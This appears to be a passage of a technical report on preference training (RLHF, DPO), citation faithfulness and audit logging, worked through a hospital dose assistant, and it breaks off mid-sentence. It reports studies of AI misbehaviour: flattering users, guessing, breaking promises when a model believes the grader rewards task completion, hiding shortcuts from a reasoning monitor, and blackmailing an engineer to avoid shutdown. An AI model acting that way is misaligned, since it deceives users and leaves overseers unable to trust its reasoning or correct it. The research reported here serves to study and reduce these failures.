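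The multiplication also makes RLHF a poor way to teach new facts, because RLHF mostly reweights answers that the model can already produce. An answer that starts with a probability of 0.1% and scores 2 points above the rest reaches only 0.7%. Real training only approximates the ideal formula, because it works from a sample of questions and changes weights that every answer shares.

### What comparisons can teach

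OpenAI brought the method to wide attention in 2022 with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained in these three stages. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The training had made the smaller model much more likely to do what the user asked, though it did not know more than the original, which often just continued the text. ChatGPT followed later that year.

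Comparisons suit qualities that belong to a whole answer. Fine-tuning adds up the log-probabilities of single tokens, so it counts one wrong digit in a dose as one token among many. A reward model scores the complete answer and can give it a much lower score for that digit, if the raters did. Srivastava and Aggarwal write that supervised training can teach coherence or safety if the examples contain enough of it, but does not optimise those qualities directly.

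RLHF is well suited to controlling tone, since raters can recognise a condescending reply even if they cannot define condescension. It also helps with refusals, because training can directly lower the probability of a harmful answer rather than only show the model a polite alternative.

The advantage is perhaps greatest for admitting uncertainty. Written examples can teach a model to bluff, as the experiments on new facts showed. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers. If it is usually wrong about rare drugs and each wrong answer scores below "I don't know", training will make it more likely to admit ignorance about those drugs in particular. This works only if the scoring detects the wrong answers.

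### Preferences without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the derivation above to skip a stage. The rearranged formula expresses an answer's reward through the probabilities of the new and the starting model. When the developer puts this into the formula for comparisons, β log Z cancels, because both answers respond to the same question:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β log(p(A) / p₀(A)) − β log(p(B) / p₀(B)))

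The training program can adjust the language model's own weights until this formula predicts the recorded choices. It needs no reward model and no new answers during training. At the start, p equals p₀, so the formula gives the preferred answer a 50% chance of being chosen. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, this chance rises to 80%.

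DPO is simpler and more stable than PPO, but it learns only from answer pairs collected in advance. Its formula also depends only on the difference between the terms for the preferred and rejected answers. Training can therefore succeed while both answers become less probable, as long as the rejected one falls further. The lost probability then goes to answers that nobody compared, which in a dosing assistant could include a dose that neither answer recommended.

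In *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested what DPO adds to supervised fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two small models on each of several medical tasks, then trained the best fine-tuned version further with DPO, using the same examples plus a rejected answer for each.

| Task and measure | Llama 3 8B: original | fine-tuned | with DPO | Mistral 7B: original | fine-tuned | with DPO |
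|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising urinary infections (F1) | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Open-ended medical exam questions (correct) | 7% | 28% | 36% | 22% | 33% | 40% |
| Summarising discharge notes (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.34 | 3.93 | 3.98 | 4.08 |
| Choosing who answers a patient's message (F1) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.52 or 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Judging whether the message is urgent (F1) | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

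The paper gives two different figures for one of the Mistral results. The infection task had an explicit rule that white cells in the urine count as an infection only if the patient also has urinary symptoms. The models learned that rule from fine-tuning alone, and DPO added nothing. DPO significantly improved results on the exam questions, the summaries and the choice between a doctor and a medical assistant. On urgency, it helped Llama considerably but left Mistral slightly below its untrained score.

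Savage and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning strengthens simple associations between words, while DPO's contrast between good and bad answers teaches more complex patterns. This explanation fits the message tasks poorly because each had only two possible labels. The right label already implied the rejected one, so the DPO pairs contained no extra information. The gain may have come from the second round of training or from the way DPO adjusts the weights. Comparing DPO with a second round of ordinary fine-tuning would have helped settle this.

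The summary scores have another weakness. GPT-4 wrote the preferred summaries and graded the results, while an older Llama model wrote the rejected summaries, so the models may have scored well partly because they learned to write like GPT-4. The exam results are more reliable because at least two doctors graded every answer and agreed 97% of the time, but the best model still got 60% of the questions wrong. For a hospital, the results support trying DPO on tasks that need judgement once fine-tuning has stopped helping, and testing each model separately.

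### Other judges

Human comparisons are expensive, so developers often let another model make them, an approach called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Srivastava and Aggarwal report that it performs about as well as human feedback and costs much less. In its best-known form, Constitutional AI, the model also criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles.

A hospital cannot inspect millions of comparisons, but it can read written principles such as Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its general-access models and which the company uses in training. Anthropic also warns in it that Claude's behaviour may not always match the description. The document therefore describes the developer's aims, and the hospital still has to measure how the model behaves.

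When a program can check the answer, as with a sum or code that must pass a test, it can replace the judge. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and developers use it heavily to train models to reason. The reward is objective, but it covers only what the program checks.

Mishra, Awasthi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models*, provide a very clear case. They trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 medical prompts with a reward made of four parts:

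- up to 1 point for length, which an answer earned in full at 50 words
- up to 1 point for variety, calculated as the share of different words
- 0.3 points for containing a full stop, comma, exclamation mark or question mark
- a deduction of 0.3 points for answers under five words

The average answer grew from 34.2 to 62.8 tokens and from 2.1 to 4.6 sentences. On the five questions that the team examined closely, the longer answers were better organised and listed more warning signs, with no obvious loss of accuracy. But the reward had no medical component, so a sentence recommending 4 grams would have received the same reward as one that differed only in recommending 3. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that the model's earlier training kept the answers sound.

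A better reward for the hospital would come from a program that compares the dose in the answer with the dose in the supplied guideline. But a hospital that can write this program can also run it on every live answer to block wrong doses, whereas training with the reward only makes them rarer.

### What is rewarded and what was meant

The central objection to RLHF is that training increases whatever behavior earns reward, and this is never exactly what the developer meant. The two are often close enough that nobody notices the difference, but they diverge when there is an easier way to score well than doing what the developer meant.

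Training a model to maximise user approval can teach it to flatter. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of its release because the model praised users excessively and endorsed their bad ideas. The company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and it believed that the update's changes had weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it.

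Rewards can also encourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist partly because most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right then earns 0.2 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. A model trained or selected on such scores will learn to guess. If a wrong answer instead lost 252 points, the penalty that matched the hospital's costs in the first section, even a guess with a 99% chance of being right would lose 1.5 points on average. Human raters can create the same incentive to guess if they can't check an answer and prefer a precise one to an honest refusal.

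In both cases, the model could have learned a habit that happened to earn reward, without representing the scoring process. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for more troubling models, whose behaviour depends on their beliefs about what the grader (whatever scores the outputs, such as a reward model or a test program) rewards. These models are hard to detect because a model that follows the grader acts identically to one that follows its developer as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

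The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what the models believed. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that valued honesty, and the other swapped these preferences. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have worked less well, since a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

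| Stage of o3's training | Promises broken when the model believed the grader rewarded task completion | When it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often with no documents as with the first set. It became mostly honest only when it believed honesty would be rewarded. In 14 separate coding tests, where the documents disagreed about style, later versions again sided more with the grader. The model's choices between two parties that were not graders changed comparatively little over training, so training had not simply made it more responsive to documents.

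These were intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, so the percentages do not describe any product. Much of that training also differed from RLHF in the narrow sense. The mechanism is still relevant because it weakens the evidence from tests. A model that acts carefully to earn a grader's reward may pass every safety test and then behave differently when no grader seems to be present. Højmark and colleagues expect this tendency to grow as developers do more reinforcement learning. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical reason. For the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

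Penalising bad behaviour can make a model mention it less without making it rarer. Google discovered this by accident in a small training run that was not part of any product, where a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of cheating in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run.

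In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty had trained the model not to mention them. A hospital that reviews its assistant by reading its reasoning has the same problem if the developer trained that reasoning to look good. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, so the problem may also be growing.

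### Whether good behaviour carries over

A developer cannot compare answers for every situation where people will use the model. RLHF's usefulness in a hospital therefore depends on how well its effects carry over to cases that nobody rated.

In tests on fictional dilemmas, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to a gap in the training. Nearly all the data that taught the models to behave well came from conversations, and most of it was standard RLHF data. In the tests, the models worked as agents with access to email and other tools, and their good conduct in conversation did not carry over.

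They first tried to reduce misconduct by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of the assistant behaving well in dilemmas similar to the test, but the rate fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting the examples with the same kind of reward model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even worse, probably because that model rated responses to such dilemmas inaccurately. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1%.

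A quite different set of examples, in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice, did as well with one twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on them also did better in a broader audit than the models trained on test-like cases. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons for good behaviour can work better than demonstrating the behaviour alone. Most of these experiments used supervised training, but the team reports similar effects from using the same prompts in reinforcement learning. The improvements also persisted through later reinforcement learning.

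The same team improved its reinforcement learning by adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety conversations. Misconduct in the agent tests dropped substantially, even though the tools were useless for the requests. If the presence of tools in the context matters this much, a deployer should not assume that training on plain conversations covers an assistant with retrieved documents and a form to fill in. An, Zhang and Dredze's finding that retrieval can weaken refusals is consistent with this.

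Other work suggests that the preference data alone do not determine what a model learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents that discussed different sets of principles, then gave both identical alignment training. The models came to generalise in line with different values. A team at Google DeepMind found that most safety-related properties of Gemini seemed to come from the original training on general text and from supervised fine-tuning, rather than from reinforcement learning. The team warns against applying this finding to other models, but it is a reason not to credit RLHF with all of a model's good behaviour.

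Researchers disagree on how optimistic to be about alignment training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop further training against ten known failures. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in December 2026, says that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

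These positions conflict less than they seem to. Chen and colleagues chose failures that existing benchmarks could measure, and Kutasov and colleagues succeeded after trying many datasets, several of which barely worked. Lindsey describes what often happens across a company's efforts. Good generalisation is evidently possible, but neither developers nor deployers can assume it without testing the new situation.

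### Why most deployers use a finished model

A hospital could in principle do its own preference training. It would need many comparisons of model outputs by people qualified to judge them, access to the weights, and staff who can tell whether the model has improved or has only learned to get higher scores from its grader. Savage and colleagues complained in 2025 that the leading commercial developers did not offer DPO, but access is less of an obstacle now that Google Cloud offers preference tuning for some Gemini models.

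The better reason to leave preference training to the developer is that the hospital would mostly repeat the developer's work. The hospital wants an assistant that follows instructions, writes clearly, refuses to help with poisoning and admits ignorance. Developers have already trained for all of this with far more data than a hospital could collect. The hospital's particular requirements, such as its dose limits and its hand-over rule, are facts and explicit rules that it can supply in the context. Additional training could also weaken the behaviour the developer trained for, as fine-tuning on harmless examples weakened refusals.

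The disadvantage is that the hospital takes on somebody else's preferences. Raters for a general chatbot may prefer a direct number to a referral to a pharmacist, and the model has been trained on their preferences. The hospital can respond by choosing between models, and the choice can matter a great deal. In the tests with missing information, GPT-6 Astra consulted the user twice as often as Gemini 3.5 Flash. Rankings based on users' votes are a poor guide because they favour the same pleasing answers that misled OpenAI. The hospital should also treat every new version as a new model, because the GPT-4o update changed the model's behaviour even though the deployers who relied on it had changed nothing.

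### Caution in dosing answers

Suppose the hospital nevertheless wants to train its assistant to be more cautious. Of 1,000 daily questions, 900 contain all the patient data and 100 don't. The assistant refers 5% of the complete questions to a pharmacist, which is unnecessary, and 60% of the incomplete ones, which is too few. The hospital's pharmacists could write pairs in which a referral always beats a number. If training then gave referrals an advantage of 2 points on every question, with β at 1, the ideal formula would predict the following:

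| | Before | Referral always preferred | Preferred answer depends on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete questions answered with a dose | 40 a day | 8 a day | 8 a day |
| Complete questions referred needlessly | 45 a day | 252 a day | 6 a day |

With one-sided pairs, the assistant would miss far fewer incomplete questions, but it would refer more than a quarter of the complete ones to the pharmacist unnecessarily. Staff would soon learn to ignore the referrals or stop using the assistant. The last column assumes that in half the pairs, the data are complete and a plain answer is preferred to a referral. It also assumes that the model can distinguish complete questions from incomplete ones. If it can't, the opposing preferences will cancel each other out.

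Pharmacists should judge the pairs, with the current guideline open, because a nurse in a hurry may prefer the answer with a number in it. They should judge the content of an answer rather than how careful it sounds. "The limit is 4 grams, but please consult a pharmacist if unsure" sounds cautious but gives the wrong dose. If judges reward the tone, the assistant will learn to add such warnings to every answer.

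A hospital using a finished model can test for the same faults without training anything. To measure flattery, it can ask each of 100 questions about changed limits twice, once neutrally and once with a remark such as "I'm fairly sure it's still 4 grams", and count how often the remark changes a right answer into a wrong one. To make the test harder for the model to distinguish from normal use, staff can take real questions, keep their abbreviations and spelling mistakes, and send them through the normal system. They can then compare the referral rate in the test with the rate on similar live questions. If the assistant is noticeably more cautious in the test, the hospital should trust the live rate.

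## Tracing an output to its source

Suppose the dose assistant writes "4 grams" one morning and cites the new guideline, which gives 3. The dose checker withholds the answer, and the hospital wants to know where the figure came from. It is asking for traceability, the ability to work back from an output to whatever produced it. The word covers three separate questions:

- **Support:** which source backs the statement? The cited guideline contradicts this one.
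- **Cause:** what made the model write it? The figure may have come from the weights, or from a forgotten set of training slides that the search also retrieved.
- **Configuration:** which model version, prompt, documents and settings were in use at that moment?

Answering one of these questions may not help answer the others. A document can support a statement even if the model didn't use it, and a perfect record of the configuration may let the hospital reproduce an error but not explain it.

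| Method | Support | Cause | Configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | only for facts written into the prompt | remove or change the instruction and run the question again | the deployer's prompt, in dated versions; the developer's own instructions are often secret |
| Retrieval | the cited passage, if it really backs the statement | remove or change the passage and run the question again | the passages, the corpus version and the search settings |
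| Fine-tuning | none in the weights; needs a separate search | retrain without some examples, or estimate the effect | the training set and the resulting weights |
| RLHF | none in the weights; needs a separate search | mostly out of reach for anyone but the developer | a version name; the developer holds the rest |

Fine-tuning and RLHF don't help trace an output to its source because they adjust the model's weights and don't store documents. A model can still generate a reference without retrieving it, but the reference can be wrong like any other generated text, so someone has to look it up.

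### Whether the citation supports the statement

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, divides support into three questions: whether the source exists, whether it backs the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. A program can answer the first by looking up the source. The legal research tools mostly failed on the other two, citing real cases for claims those cases did not support, and medical systems have the same weakness.

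The best-known measurement comes from SourceCheckup, an automated method that pairs each statement in an answer with its cited source and has a language model judge whether the source supports it. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that GPT-4 agreed with a panel of doctors on 88% of such judgements. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) then applied the method to seven models and 800 questions. Depending on the model, the cited sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of responses. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's statements lacked support.

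Newer models still have the problem, though its size depends on how you count partial support. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test built on open questions in biomedicine, examined 4,649 citations of real papers by three recent models. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and was the wrong paper in 15.9%. Partial support is risky when the claim includes a dose. If the assistant writes "3 grams a day, including for patients with kidney disease" and the source gives only the 3 grams, the unsupported part could harm a patient with kidney disease.

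One remedy is to make the model quote its source word for word, so that a program can confirm that the quotation exists. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14 models, four clinical guidelines and 222 questions. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. Full support was 75.6% for GPT-5.4 and 78.3% for GPT-5 mini, the best model on this measure. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. The model had usually quoted too little, which is much easier to fix than an invented claim.

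A statement can be supported by its cited source and still be wrong. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google and examined the AI Overviews, the generated summaries above the search results. After correcting for the errors of their automatic judge, they estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements that had citations. A further 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation. Summaries with no sources were more common for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%). How well the citations supported an overview was unrelated to its accuracy by doctors' standards, so readers could not use citation quality to judge accuracy.

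Better links to sources may make readers more confident in an answer, which is a benefit only if the links are right. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a system that splits an answer into single facts and links each to a source document. It also cites a randomized study in which doctors trusted recommendations presented this way substantially more than those with conventional explanations.

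### Whether the model used the source

A model can write an answer from what it learned in training and then cite a retrieved document that happens to agree. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) calls this post-rationalization. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany may write "Berlin" from its weights and cite a passage that also gives Berlin. The citation is correct because the passage supports the statement, but it is not faithful because the passage did not help to cause the statement. A reader cannot tell this from the text, which would be the same if the model had used the passage.

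Wallat and colleagues tested the model Command R+ for unfaithful citations. They took a phrase that the model had cited, added it to a different passage and asked the question again. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

The last figure is hard to interpret without a control. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5 7B and found that passages already cited for something else kept their citations 79% to 90% of the time after planting. They kept them every time without planting, so the high rate does not show that planting had an effect. For relevant but uncited passages, where the control rate was zero, planting four words moved the citation in 9.1% to 14.8% of claims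 on three sets of Wikipedia questions and in 2.9% on a set from the wider web. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger, but after planting it cited the plot summary of a Batman television episode instead.

Three other models, trained from the same starting weights with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, did no better. The study would probably have detected a change of about seven percentage points. Rewarding correct answers evidently does little to improve citations.

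Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found a possible reason in Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each question with a relevant document and again with an irrelevant one, then copied internal values from one run to the other to see which changed the decision to cite. That decision depended heavily on whether a name in the question also appeared in the document. Strengthening the responsible components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers. Citing and answering therefore seem to run partly in parallel, at least in this small model and for questions about single facts.

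The original passage was still in the context, so a citation that follows matching words does not prove that the answer came from memory. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested for memory directly. They found a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. The model should give the false number if it used the passages and repeat the original if it relied on memory.

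| Model | Claims answered from memory | Of these, claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.5% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.3% | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.3% | 50 of 56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 66 of 70 |

The rates depend on how implausible the false number is. Changing a year by 2 to 5 years instead of 18 to 40 cut the 14B model's rate from 13.3% to 8.5%. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model reported the number in the passage, gave the one it remembered, and objected that the source looked wrong, which the smaller models almost never did. This would help a hospital when a document contains a typing error, but it would be a nuisance when the local limit is deliberately lower than the published one.

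Abbas and colleagues also tried the usual automatic check, in which a model judges whether a passage supports a claim. It was no better than chance at telling whether an answer came from memory or from the passages, even though the altered passages contradicted the remembered numbers. Checking whether the cited passage contains the claimed number would have worked much better. For Qwen2.5 7B, the number appeared in the passage for none of the 35 answers from memory and for 96.5% of the cited answers that came from the passages. The hospital can check doses the same way, which would catch "4 grams" attached to a guideline that gives 3.

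Comparing an answer with the guideline cannot show whether the model used the guideline or its memory when the two agree, as they do for every limit that has not changed. The figure is right and the citation supports it, but a model that relied on memory will keep giving the old figure after the guideline is revised. The hospital can check for this beforehand by changing the limits in a test copy of its guidelines and counting how often the answers change to match.

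### What an instruction did

The hospital can read its own prompt, date every version and see exactly which rule applied on a given day. But the text of a rule does not reveal whether the rule caused an answer. For that, the hospital has to run the same questions with and without the rule. If a behaviour occurs at a rate p₁ with the instruction and p₀ without it, and the instruction never suppresses the behaviour, then

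share of cases due to the instruction = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

McMillan's coding agent never wrote the required comment without the rule, so the rule accounts for every comment. The career agent asked challenging questions at a rate of 1.2% with the instruction and 1.1% without it, so the instruction accounts for only about one in twelve of the challenging questions asked with it, and even that difference could be chance.

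Removing one rule can also be misleading. If a worked example in the prompt teaches the same behaviour, deleting only the rule changes nothing, even though the rule and the example together have a large effect. The hospital should then remove both. It cannot remove the developer's instructions, which Neumann and colleagues point out can change at short notice.

### Which training text was responsible

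For knowledge in the weights, a training example's causal effect is defined as how the output would change if that example had been missing from the training data. Nobody can retrain a large model once for every document, so researchers estimate this effect with influence functions. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains and tests these methods.

The idea is easiest to follow for a model with a single weight w. Training on n examples finds the value of w at which the average loss is lowest. (The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the wanted text.) At that point the slope of the average loss is zero. Removing one example z tilts the curve slightly, and the lowest point moves by about

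slope of z's loss / (n × H)

where H is the curvature, a measure of how sharply the average loss bends. Multiplying this shift by the slope of the loss on the answer in question gives the change in that loss:

change ≈ (slope for the answer × slope for z) / (n × H)

If the slopes are −2 and −3, n is 1,000 and H is 0.5, removing the example raises the loss by 6/500 = 0.012. This would lower an answer's probability from 70% to about 69.2%. In a real model, the slopes are lists of billions of numbers and H is a table with billions of rows and columns, too large to invert exactly. The method also assumes that training reached a true minimum, but developers rarely train language models that far.

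Sindlinger and colleagues tested such estimates by training small models with and without the sentences that contained a particular fact or point of grammar. The highest-scoring examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain that fact or point of grammar. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers changed the training data.

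Tracing is particularly difficult when many training documents repeat the same fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. With one document per fact, a standard method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents. With 50 documents per fact, it found fewer than 10%. Keyword search stayed accurate throughout, helped by the distinctive names in the invented facts. Changing how the methods score individual tokens recovered 35 to 72 percentage points.

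Part of the difficulty lies in the question itself. If 5,000 documents give the 4-gram limit, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each has an influence near zero although together they caused the answer. The computation required is another obstacle. *dattri-LLM* (2026), which presents software for estimating influence, reports checking the estimates against actual retraining on models of up to 7 billion weights, using a training set of 512 sequences of 128 tokens, or about 65,000 tokens.

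Matching text takes far less computation. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches the 4.6 trillion training tokens of OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers sorted every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow it, so the tool can look up a phrase without reading the whole collection. It finds the longest passages of an answer that appear word for word in the training data, keeps the most unusual ones and displays documents that contain them. This takes about 4.5 seconds per answer on one server with 40 terabytes of fast storage. It also requires the complete training data, which most commercial developers do not release.

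Liu and colleagues warn that users should not assume that the documents shown caused the output. The phrase "no more than 4 grams a day" could appear in thousands of documents, and deleting the few shown would not change the model's answer. A model can also learn the 4-gram limit from a leaflet that allows "eight 500-milligram tablets in 24 hours", but a search for the model's wording will miss that leaflet. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found this weakness in code, where renaming the variables in a longer copied piece stopped OLMoTrace from ranking the true source first. A match does show that the wording existed before the model wrote it, which is useful in a dispute about copying.

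The hospital has a better chance of tracing an answer to its own fine-tuning, because it has all the examples. It can use keyword search to find the 20 that mention the drug, retrain without them and compare the answers. It should train several models with the 20 examples and several without, because Fujita and colleagues got noticeably different classifiers from identical examples. If both groups answer "4 grams" equally often, the figure probably came from the developer's training.

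### What a published constitution reveals

Tracing an output to RLHF requires the comparisons, the reward model and the versions of the model from before and after training, which the developer has but the hospital does not. Outsiders can often read a description of the intended behaviour, such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec.

These documents let the hospital trace an output to a stated intention. If the assistant refuses a question about lethal doses, staff can look for a principle that calls for the refusal. If they find one, a new version of the model will probably refuse too, and the hospital should design its system to allow for that. If they find none, they have a specific fault to report. Dated versions of the documents also help show whether a change in behaviour followed a change in policy.

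They do not let anyone trace the refusal to its cause. It might come from the principle, from raters who disliked such answers, from refusals in the fine-tuning data or from the developer's hidden instructions, and the text would look the same. To test one principle, someone would have to retrain the model without it. Li and colleagues' experiment with two sets of principles came close to this but showed only that the documents influenced the models' values in general, not which sentence led to which answer.

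### What a log must hold

The question of configuration is the only one that the hospital can largely settle in advance, by recording the right things. In Pharmaceutical Online's *Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP* (2026), an interview about the drug industry's quality rules, the consultant Ulrich Köllisch recommends a controlled register of approved model versions and audit records that link each response to its original source material. To replay a single answer from the dose assistant, the log needs more than that:

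| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| exact model version and any fine-tuned weights | a general name such as "latest" can point to a new model next month |
| the full context in its original order, including the system prompt, conversation and retrieved passages | a file name is useless once somebody has edited the file |
| version and search score of each passage, and versions of the corpus, embedding model and reranker | these show whether the search or the model failed |
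| temperature, reasoning setting, random seed if available, output schema, and any tool calls with their results | each can change the answer |
| the raw answer, the checker's decision, the limit in the database at that moment, and what the nurse saw | the model's output and the displayed answer may differ |
| time, ward, user and any later correction | these link the answer to what happened to the patient |

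Storing the log is cheap, since 1,000 questions a day, at 5,000 tokens per question and 3.5 characters per token, take up about 6.4 gigabytes a year. Managing it is harder because it contains patient data, so the hospital has to restrict who can read it and decide when to delete it.

Replaying even a complete log may not reproduce the same words, because hosted models can vary at temperature 0 and developers retire old versions. The stored answer is the evidence of what happened, and new runs help estimate how likely it was. Suppose the hospital replays the morning's question 100 times and gets "4 grams" 25 times. It then removes the old training slides from the context and repeats the test, and the count falls to 1. The slides caused most of the errors, and staff can withdraw them. If the first replay had produced no errors, that would not have ruled out a problem with the assistant, since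 100 answers without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%.

### Record-keeping duties

The European Union's AI Act requires much less detail than this. Article 12 requires providers of high-risk systems to build in automatic event logging over the system's lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. The Act does not list prompts or retrieved passages among the things to record. The hospital's duties under these articles depend partly on whether its changes to a model make it a provider.

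Software that recommends doses will often be high-risk, because it counts as a medical device that an outside body must assess. The Act, as adopted in 2024, applies these duties to such devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until August 2028. Either way, the duties do not apply to the hospital yet. For the Act's other listed high-risk uses, such as deciding who receives public benefits, the original date was 2 August 2026 and the proposed date was December 2027. A benefits office should check the current consolidated text before relying on the later date.

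Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The summary describes collections of data, so a hospital can use it to see what kinds of text a model learned from but not to link an answer to a specific document.

In the United States, traceability can affect whether medical software counts as a device. Section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts some software that advises health professionals, on several conditions. One is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and does not have to rely primarily on the software. A citation that the model added after generating its advice might look like such a basis, so it is worth testing whether the cited passages support the advice.

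If the software is a device, its manufacturer must follow the Food and Drug Administration's Quality Management System Regulation, in force since 2 February 2026. The regulation adopts the international standard ISO 13485, under which manufacturers keep records of design, changes and complaints for the device's lifetime and for at least two years after release. Under Part 803 of the agency's rules, a hospital that uses the device must report, within ten working days, deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused or contributed to, and keep its file on each event for two years. None of these rules expressly requires the hospital to store every prompt and answer, but without those records it would struggle to establish whether the software contributed to an injury.

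## Cost, access and upkeep

Logging, testing and correcting an assistant all take staff time, and in a service as small as the hospital's, staff time costs more than the model does. One formula covers all four methods:

total cost = S + V × c + U + n × R

S is the cost of setting up the service, V is the number of answers, and c is the cost per answer. U is the cost of routine upkeep, such as removing expired documents. R is the cost of one full retest, and n is the number of changes that require one.

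### A year of the dose assistant

Suppose a pharmacist's or engineer's time costs $100 an hour, and the assistant answers 1,000 questions a day, or 365,000 a year. Each question uses 5,000 tokens of context: 1,500 for instructions and worked examples, 3,000 for retrieved passages, and 500 for the question and conversation. The answer adds another 200 tokens, and any written reasoning would cost extra.

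GPT-6.2 Sol, a mid-priced model, costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's November 2026 price list, *Flagship models*. At those prices, an answer with 5,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens costs 1.45 cents, made up of 1 cent for input, 0.2 cents for output and 0.25 cents for OpenAI's file search. The retrieved passages and the search account for 59% of the total.

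A retest costs far more. Ruling out a failure rate above 0.4% took about 760 consecutive correct answers, and at three minutes each a pharmacist needs 38 hours to grade them, which comes to $3,800. If set-up takes 80 hours, document upkeep takes an hour a week, and three changes a year need a full retest, the first year costs

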